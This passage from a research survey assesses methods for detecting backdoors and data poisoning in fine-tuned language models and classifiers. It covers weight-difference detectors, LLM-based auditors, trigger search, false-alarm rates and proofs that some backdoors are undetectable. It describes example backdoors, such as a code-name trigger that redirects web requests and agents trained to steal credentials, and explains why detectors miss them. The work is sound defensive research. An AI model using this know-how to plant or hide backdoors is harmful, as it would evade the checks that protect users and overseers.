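The detector does very well in the first column of results, but in the second it is hardly better than guessing on one kind of toxic backdoor and usually wrong on the other. An AUROC of 0.263 means it gave the clean adapter a higher score than the poisoned one in about 74% of pairs. A defender who knew this could reverse the verdicts, but finding it out requires labelled examples of the kind that were missing.

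AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that decides during training how many directions to give each matrix. This changes the singular values whether or not the data is poisoned. The detector had already seen the backdoor in the last row in adapters trained by other methods, so a harmless change in the training method was enough to make it fail. The detector still reached AUROCs of at least 0.992 when Pitzalis and colleagues left out variants closer to LoRA one at a time.

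A defender also can't choose a threshold from AUROC alone. To calculate accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold to flag as many adapters as were poisoned in the test set. They acknowledge that a defender wouldn't know this number, and that their accuracy figures measure how well the scores separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, not how the detector would perform in use. The threshold matters a great deal on a public hub, where most adapters are presumably clean and even a low false-positive rate could produce more false alarms than real detections.

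### Comparing an update with known updates

An alternative to summary statistics is to ask which known updates the suspect's update resembles. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, developed a method of this kind called TRACE. They fine-tuned copies of a base model to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. The average update of the harmful copies serves as the harmful prototype, and the averages of the other two groups are combined into a harmless one. TRACE finds the mixture of the two prototypes that comes closest to the suspect's update, with no negative amounts allowed:

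update ≈ a × harmful prototype + b × harmless prototype

The score is a/(a + b).

Suppose each update has only three numbers, the harmful prototype is (1, 0, 0) and the harmless one is (0, 1, 0). An update of (1, 3, 0) gives a = 1 and b = 3, so its score is 0.25. Real updates have millions of numbers, but the method needs only the inner products between updates.

TRACE worked very well on the problem it was designed for. In four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its score rose steadily with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. As a control, Bao and colleagues also compared pairs of models trained on the same prompts in the same order, where the only difference was whether the training answers complied or refused. TRACE distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.988, so it was detecting what the models had learned to do, not merely which prompts they had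 seen. The backdoor detectors described above have no comparable control.

These models complied with harmful requests whether or not a trigger was present. When the team tested models that produced toxic replies only after the token SolidGoldMagikarp, the average AUROC fell to 0.232. The prototypes didn't include this kind of change, which can make the score misleadingly low. In the toy example, an update of (0, 1, 5) gives a = 0 and b = 1, so it gets the most harmless score possible, 0, although most of it points in a direction that neither prototype covers. In the real test, models trained on 25% or 50% poisoned data scored lower than every clean model they were compared with.

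Bao and colleagues then added a third prototype, the average update of 24 backdoored models. In the toy example, a backdoor prototype of (0, 0, 1) would receive a coefficient of 5 and raise the combined score to 5/6. In the real models, the average AUROC rose to 0.721, but the results were uneven:

| Base model | Original prototypes | With a backdoor prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.146 | 0.990 |
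| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.260 | 0.719 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.385 | 0.615 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.135 | 0.563 |

The improvement also required all 24 reference models; with eight, the average was only about 0.35. The reference models and the test models came from the same poisoned dataset and shared the same trigger, so the defender would already need to know the attack. TRACE has therefore been shown to detect a known backdoor in a new checkpoint, with varying success, but not an unknown one.

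Bao and colleagues tested two other methods on these models. A version of PEFTGuard adapted to backdoors scored 0.565, and a method from *Watch the Weights* based on the singular value decomposition scored 0.456. PEFTGuard's result is surprising because Sun and colleagues had reported 100% accuracy on backdoors made from the same dataset. The two studies trained their adapters differently, and the newer one had few poisoned models for training the detectors. It isn't clear which difference mattered most, but a near-perfect score on one collection of adapters evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on another, even for the same backdoor.

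### Do poisoned updates move the weights further?

A model that learns a backdoor as well as its normal task might move further from the base model than one that learns only the task. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this on the agents they had trained to steal credentials. For each weight tensor, they compared the distribution of values before and after fine-tuning, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To compute it, one finds the share of weights below a given cut-off in each model, and takes the largest difference between the two shares at any cut-off. They used the highest statistic among a model's tensors as its distance from the base model.

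| Base model | Benign fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

A value of 0.0067 means that the share of weights below any given cut-off changes by at most 0.67 percentage points. The poisoned models moved further at both sizes. They had also trained on twice as many conversations, which could have explained the difference, but they had still moved further when Pallakonda and colleagues compared checkpoints after the same number of training steps.

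The distance means little without a benign model for comparison. In the table, the benign 8B model moved four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no single threshold would work for both. The defender needs the base model and a benign model trained with the suspect's recipe, so only model hubs and safety teams with the resources to train one can use the method. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a publisher can misstate the recipe, but they haven't tested how much error in it the method tolerates. There is only one benign model at each size, so it's unclear how much the distance varies between harmless training runs.

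The statistic can miss changes to the weights because it compares only their distribution and ignores their positions. If fine-tuning changed the weights from (1, 2, 3, 4) to (4, 3, 2, 1), the distance would be zero even though every weight had changed.

Other measurements of distance conflict on whether backdoors increase it. The update's norm separated poisoned adapters perfectly in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, but in tests by Bao and colleagues it did no better than chance at any poisoning rate. With 50% poisoned data, its AUROC was 0.125, so the poisoned updates were usually smaller than the clean ones. One possible reason is that the poisoned half of the data taught a single repetitive behaviour, which may take a smaller change than learning a variety of good answers. The size of an update also depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, which caused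 Khilar's false alarms. A large update is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless the defender can reproduce the training closely.

### Learning what a normal update looks like

All the detectors above need poisoned examples or a matching benign model. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) introduces MIST, which avoids both by measuring how much harmless updates vary and flagging any update outside that range. MIST is intended for organisations that train a classifier on trusted data and later update it with data they haven't fully checked.

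MIST first creates examples of harmless updates. It splits the trusted training data in half, trains a model on the first half, fine-tunes it on the second, and repeats this with different splits until it has 15 before-and-after pairs of models. It runs both models in each pair on the same clean test images and records the values in a late layer just before the nonlinear function. It then makes a histogram of these values for each class and measures how far each histogram moved during fine-tuning. With ten classes, each harmless update gives a list of ten distances.

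MIST also makes a list for the real update and measures how far it is from the average of the 15 harmless lists, taking into account how much each distance in the list normally varies and which distances tend to rise together. With a single class, MIST would flag an update more than about 3.3 standard deviations from the average. With ten classes, the corresponding threshold for the squared distance is 29.6. If harmless updates followed a Gaussian distribution exactly, only one in a thousand would exceed it.

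Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet18 image classifiers, using four datasets and eight attacks. The triggers ranged from a visible patch to faint reflections and slight warping of the image. MIST detected 286 of 320 poisoned models and flagged none of the ten clean models per dataset, for an overall accuracy of 0.95. Three established detectors, which try to reconstruct the trigger or stimulate individual neurons, had accuracies between 0.64 and 0.75. Their task was harder because they don't use an earlier clean checkpoint.

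MIST detected every poisoned traffic-sign model but only 57 of 80 poisoned face-classification models. It also became less reliable as the models kept changing. With another clean update inserted before the one under test, accuracy fell to 0.89, mainly because of false alarms, as the model had drifted from the conditions under which MIST learned what was normal. The nominal false-alarm rate of one in a thousand also warrants caution. The traffic-sign data has 43 classes, and 15 examples are too few to determine how 43 distances vary together, so MIST's estimate relies partly on a simplifying assumption.

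MIST doesn't use singular values, despite the word "spectral" in the paper's title. Besides the two checkpoints, it needs the original training data, clean test images and enough computing power to train 15 pairs of models, so it doesn't work from weights alone. These requirements are practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model, where even one extra pretraining run could be too expensive.

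The procedure could nevertheless provide the control that the tensor similarity experiment on SVHN lacked. Comparing fifteen pairs of clean bilinear classifiers would show how far the score normally falls during harmless fine-tuning and how much that fall varies. The scale is manageable, since Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on SVHN and three other datasets. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

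### Running the model on unlabelled prompts

Other auditors examine how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activations. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 ordinary, unlabeled prompts and takes the difference between their hidden states at the last token of each prompt. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then helps remove differences in writing style. The score is the size of what remains. In a small Qwen model, CANARY detected fine-tuning data containing 1% harmful medical advice, with an AUROC of 1.000, long before the harm appeared in the model's ordinary answers. It did not flag fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens.

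CANARY needs the base model, suitable prompts, the autoencoder and a clean fine-tune to set the normal level. Its main tests didn't involve a trigger, and the prompts came from the same medical domain as the harmful data. Bao and colleagues found it less accurate on their own models. Its average AUROC for distinguishing harmful fine-tuning from benign never rose above 0.80, even when all the training data was harmful.

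*TEN-GUARD* (2024) also belongs with these methods, because it decomposes tensors of activations rather than weights.

A backdoor that is inactive without its trigger may be harder to detect from activations than from weights. Pallakonda and colleagues measured both in the same agents. On 500 prompts without the trigger, the poisoned 4B model's activations differed from the base model's only 1.04 times as much as the benign model's did. The corresponding ratio for the weights was 2.20. For the 8B model, the ratios were 1.20 for activations and 1.46 for weights. The two measures are on different scales, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the 4B agent's activations on clean prompts would have given an auditor almost no evidence of the backdoor.

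## What limits detection without the trigger?

The detectors described so far flag weight changes that look unusual. Harmless fine-tuning can also produce such changes, so when few models are poisoned, most alarms may be false. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors are undetectable, but their proofs concern attackers who do more than poison data.

### Harmless changes that look like backdoors

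Suppose a company orders a fine-tuned coding model and asks the supplier to make it send web requests to the company's new domain. The weight difference will show that the model now replaces one domain with another. An attacker who wanted to steal data would cause the same kind of change. The two cases differ in whether the company asked for the change, and the weights contain no record of that.

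Fatih Bulut tested whether a language model, GPT-6 Astra, can make this distinction in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (November 2026). It judges each fine-tuned model from a brief that states what the customer ordered, six example tasks with answers, and a one-page summary of the weight difference.

A script writes the summary without running any text through the suspect model. Half of the summary's 80 rows list tokens that match the strongest directions in the weight difference, much as the logit lens does. For each of the other rows, the script takes a token from the example answers and passes its vector through the last layer's feed-forward block, once with the old weights and once with the new ones. The row lists the five tokens whose scores rose most between the two, and how many clean reference models show the same rise.

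Bulut's main backdoor sent web requests to the wrong host. If the prompt contained a code name such as "the Beech trial", the model replaced the ending "test" in the host's name with "invalid". In one model's summary, "invalid" was at the top of the row for "test", which didn't happen in any of the 22 clean reference models. The row stood out because of what the words meant. A purely statistical detector could have missed it, because the row's unusualness score of 9.9 was within the range for the clean models' top rows (5.8 to 14.2).

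Bulut fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 270M, about 1,500 times. A model counts as flagged if Astra assigned a probability above 50% to a security-relevant change outside the brief.

| Fully fine-tuned models | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoor that redirects requests | 40 of 47 |
| The same 47 models, with a brief that allows the redirect | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoor that adds a request | 6 of 15 |
| Backdoor that changes one character of the host's name | 0 of 12 |
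| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Harmless hidden rule | 0 of 16 |

The last row is the most direct test of the problem of harmless changes. Each of these 16 models followed a rule as narrow as a backdoor, obeying it on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger phrase and at most 2% of the others. In 13 models the rule renamed a variable and wrote out a command-line option in full, and in the other three it added a harmless header to web requests. A token from the rule appeared in 12 of the 16 summaries, so Astra usually had some evidence of the rule but still did not raise an alarm. But with only 16 models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. The rules were also easy to recognise as harmless, because none of them changed where a request went.

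In another check, Bulut trained 640 clean models on answers that contained "invalid" hosts as often as the backdoored models' answers did, but only where the task asked for such a host. Astra flagged five of them. This is weak evidence that Astra judges well, because the word "invalid" hardly ever appeared in these models' summaries.

Much of the detection success is due to the summary. A short script that looks for new words in host names and paths also flagged 40 of the 47 redirecting models. The script raised more false alarms than Astra, flagging 26 of the 320 clean models and three of the 16 with harmless rules, but the difference on Bulut's overall measure of accuracy was not statistically significant.

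Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters when it read the summary, half of which was empty because the adapters changed only attention matrices. When Astra instead read a comparison of the two models' outputs on the six clean example tasks, it flagged 41. Bulut had not designed the backdoors to withstand that comparison.

### Poisoned and clean training can move the weights equally far

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, compared poisoned training runs with controls. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to be sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users' false statements, and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a well-behaved copy of GPT-2 on these lists and a control copy on lists written by the original GPT-2. After 250 lists from the sycophantic model, the first copy was sycophantic about 94% of the time.

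Both copies moved almost the same distance from their common starting point, 40 to 45 units, and the change had nearly the same pattern across layers. The two copies were about 35 units apart. Vir and Bhatnagar conclude that the copies moved in very similar directions and that the poison would be hard to detect with simple weight analysis.

The distances support the second conclusion better than the first. If two weight differences both have length d and their end points are 35 apart, their cosine similarity is

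1 − 35²/(2d²)

which is 0.62 for d = 40 and 0.70 for d = 45. It would be 1 if the copies had moved in the same direction. A plot of the two main directions of change also shows them moving apart. A detector that measures only how much each layer changed would therefore miss this poison, but one that uses the direction of the change might not.

Vir and Bhatnagar do not report how far apart two clean copies end up after training on different lists, so it is unclear how much of the gap the poison caused. The poison also taught a general trait with no trigger, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

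### What a fair control has to match

A control model is informative only if its training matches the suspect's in everything except the backdoor. Four things matter most.

The simplest control model is trained without the poisoned examples, as in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026). But such a control is never trained on the trigger, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found with their own control models that merely including the trigger in the training data can leave a strong trace in the weights.

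Leaving out the poisoned examples also reduces the number of training steps. If 1,000 clean examples remain and the poison made up 10% of the full dataset, the backdoored model trained on about 1,111 examples. With the same number of passes through the data, it took 11% more steps than its control.

**Learning-rate schedule.** Many training recipes lower the learning rate over time. Over 1,000 steps, a constant rate of 0.00001 adds up to 0.01, while a rate that starts there and falls steadily to zero adds up to 0.005. If the gradients were the same throughout, plain gradient descent would move a model twice as far with the constant rate as with the falling one, even with the same data, number of steps and starting rate.

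**Narrowness of the new behaviour.** As far as Bulut knows, no earlier weight-based detector was tested on clean models with a harmless rule that changes the output as narrowly as a backdoor does. Published false-positive rates may therefore underestimate the rate in settings where people fine-tune models for narrow purposes.

What a comparison can show depends on the control:

| The control's training data | What a remaining difference could mean |
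|---|---|
| Clean examples only | The suspect trained for longer, saw the trigger, or learned a new behaviour |
| The same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers | The suspect learned to respond differently to the trigger |
| The same prompts, with a harmless special answer after the trigger | The suspect's special answer differs from the harmless one |

Bulut's matched models meet the standard in the second row. The backdoored model and its control were trained on the same tasks with the same random seed and settings, and only the answers to tasks with the trigger phrase differed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't build this control, but can invent a different trigger, attach a harmless rule to it, and see whether the detector raises an alarm.

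Having a clean model for comparison can make a backdoor much easier to detect. In an earlier experiment by Bulut, a language model was given 17 pairs of fine-tuned models, one backdoored and one clean, and picked the backdoored one every time. When it judged each model separately, it flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models. The paired test was easier because the language model knew that one of the two was backdoored. In the separate tests, it often found the changed output but would not call it a backdoor without finding the trigger.

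A defender also needs many clean models to measure a low false-positive rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the defender has to test the detector on 299 clean models without a false alarm, and for a rate below 0.1%, on about 3,000.

### When most alarms are false

Rates that low matter because poisoned models may be rare. Suppose that a public hub holds 10,000 adapters and that one in 1,000 is poisoned. A detector catches 95% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, which is about how well the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did on its own benchmark. Then:

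- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 poisoned adapters flagged
- 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 clean adapters flagged
- 9.5/(9.5 + 199.8) ≈ 4.5% of alarms real

More than 95% of the alarms are false, even though the detector is right about 98% of the time. Catching the last 5% of poisoned adapters would hardly help, but reducing the false-positive rate would:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
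|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the adapters come from. If one in ten were poisoned, perhaps because all the adapters came from a suspicious account, 84% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

A negative result is more useful. About 9,791 adapters pass the test, and on average 0.5 of them are poisoned, so the risk for an adapter that passes falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. This assumes the detector still catches 95% of the poisoned adapters on the hub. If their backdoors are of an unfamiliar kind, passing the test may reduce the risk very little.

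Checking the flagged adapters with a second detector helps if the two make different mistakes. A second detector with the same error rates and independent errors would leave about nine real alarms and four false ones. But two detectors that use the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. In Bulut's study, the script that looked for new words wrongly flagged 61 of 960 clean models (6%), but it flagged eight of the 12 clean models that Astra wrongly flagged.

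### Working without an earlier checkpoint

A defender without a trusted earlier checkpoint can't compute a weight difference. Hughes and colleagues designed ToxScreen, a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for this situation. The defender has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data or reference model.

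Trying candidates one by one was the most effective way to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 tests and ranked in the top three in 17.

These results show that a defender can often recognise a trigger in a list of candidates, but the defender must first include it in the list. Testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million prompts, and testing every ordered pair of them would take 86 billion. Even that would fail for some models in the benchmark, because their trigger is a subject and not a phrase. These models disparage Elon Musk whenever he comes up, and a defender who doesn't already suspect this won't discover it by searching through random tokens.

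A defender can sometimes discover a backdoor by guessing something related to its trigger. A model trained to drop its refusals after various phrases for Joe Biden also dropped them after "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time.

Some models were so easy to jailbreak that the trigger hardly stood out. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also changed the label, so the ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked only 345th.

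Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That may be true, but to judge it, a defender has to know how easy comparable clean models are to jailbreak, and an earlier checkpoint would provide that information.

Bulut describes another recent experiment in which the language models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audited single checkpoints. They could inspect each checkpoint's weights and run it. Researchers had planted a backdoor in 114 checkpoints by editing a few neurons. Astra flagged 73% of these and Claude flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public checkpoints, Astra flagged one and Claude two. However, Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it never declared an unedited model clean.

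### What the proofs of undetectable backdoors establish

Better detectors might avoid some of these failures, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings no better detector can exist, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

One result from Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature switches on the backdoor. Most of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to the weights. But Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt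 to hide the added component, so an inspector may well notice it.

Their other result hides the backdoor from someone who has the weights and the training data. It covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws those weights from a subtly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as solving problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

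Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

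Under these conditions, a test's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most about √(m/n), apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 numbers, this limit is 0.1 when those factors are ignored, so a test that flags 5% of clean networks could flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones.

Unlike the other backdoors in this report, this one relies on a secret pattern known to the attacker. Adding the pattern to any input changes the input greatly but barely changes the network's output. Networks of this type trained without a backdoor also have such patterns, but nobody can find them efficiently. The backdoored network therefore differs mainly in that the attacker knows one, and no inspection of the weights can reveal that knowledge.

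Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that when an attacker directly edits the weights of a pretrained image classifier, knowing the clean base weights gives the defender no extra advantage. The proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

| Result | How the backdoor enters | What the detector can see | Assumption behind undetectability |
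|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | Direct change to the model | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or the planted clique problem are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the first layer | Weights | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Direct change to the weights | Weights, including the clean base model's | Sparse PCA is hard |

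None of these attackers merely poisons the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for attackers who influence training only through the labels of their examples. If such training produces a working backdoor, it has learned the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. This kind of poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

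Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger was a high number at one secret position, the poisoned models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, neither the poisoned models nor the defenders did better than chance on new lists, although the models had memorised most of their training examples.

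The proof concerns reconstructing the trigger rule from examples labelled as triggered or not, so it does not give a detection method to a defender who lacks the trigger. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained these labels by running an existing trigger search on the backdoored model. This was enough to reconstruct rules that required up to eight different strings to appear together, but it mostly failed with ten. The search was also given the backdoored model's output in advance.

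### Does a clean earlier checkpoint get around the proofs?

Comparing checkpoints doesn't help when the backdoor is in the random numbers that set the first layer's weights. That backdoor exists before the first training step, so the run has no clean checkpoint. The first layer never changes during training, so subtracting an early checkpoint from a late one gives exactly zero there. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest instead that the customer supply the random numbers, or that the trainer prove they came from an honest source.

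A clean checkpoint helps against the signature backdoor, because comparing the two models would expose the added component. The defender could then reject the model, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

In poisoned fine-tuning, the clean checkpoint predates the attack, so the backdoor must be part of the difference between the clean and fine-tuned weights. Comparing them can show that the model's function changed, but not that the change is malicious. Choudhary and colleagues prove that telling a harmful change from a harmless one can be infeasible even with the clean weights. Their attacker edits the weights directly, so the theorem does not establish the same for poisoned fine-tuning. Even where no such proof applies, attackers who anticipate a particular detector can often defeat it.

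Some of the information a detector needs is not in either checkpoint, because whether a change is an attack depends on what the brief allowed. Astra judged each of Bulut's 47 redirecting models three times, with the same weights but a different brief: one that allowed no redirect, one that allowed the redirect the model had learned, and one that allowed a redirect to a different domain. It judged 39 of the models correctly under all three briefs.
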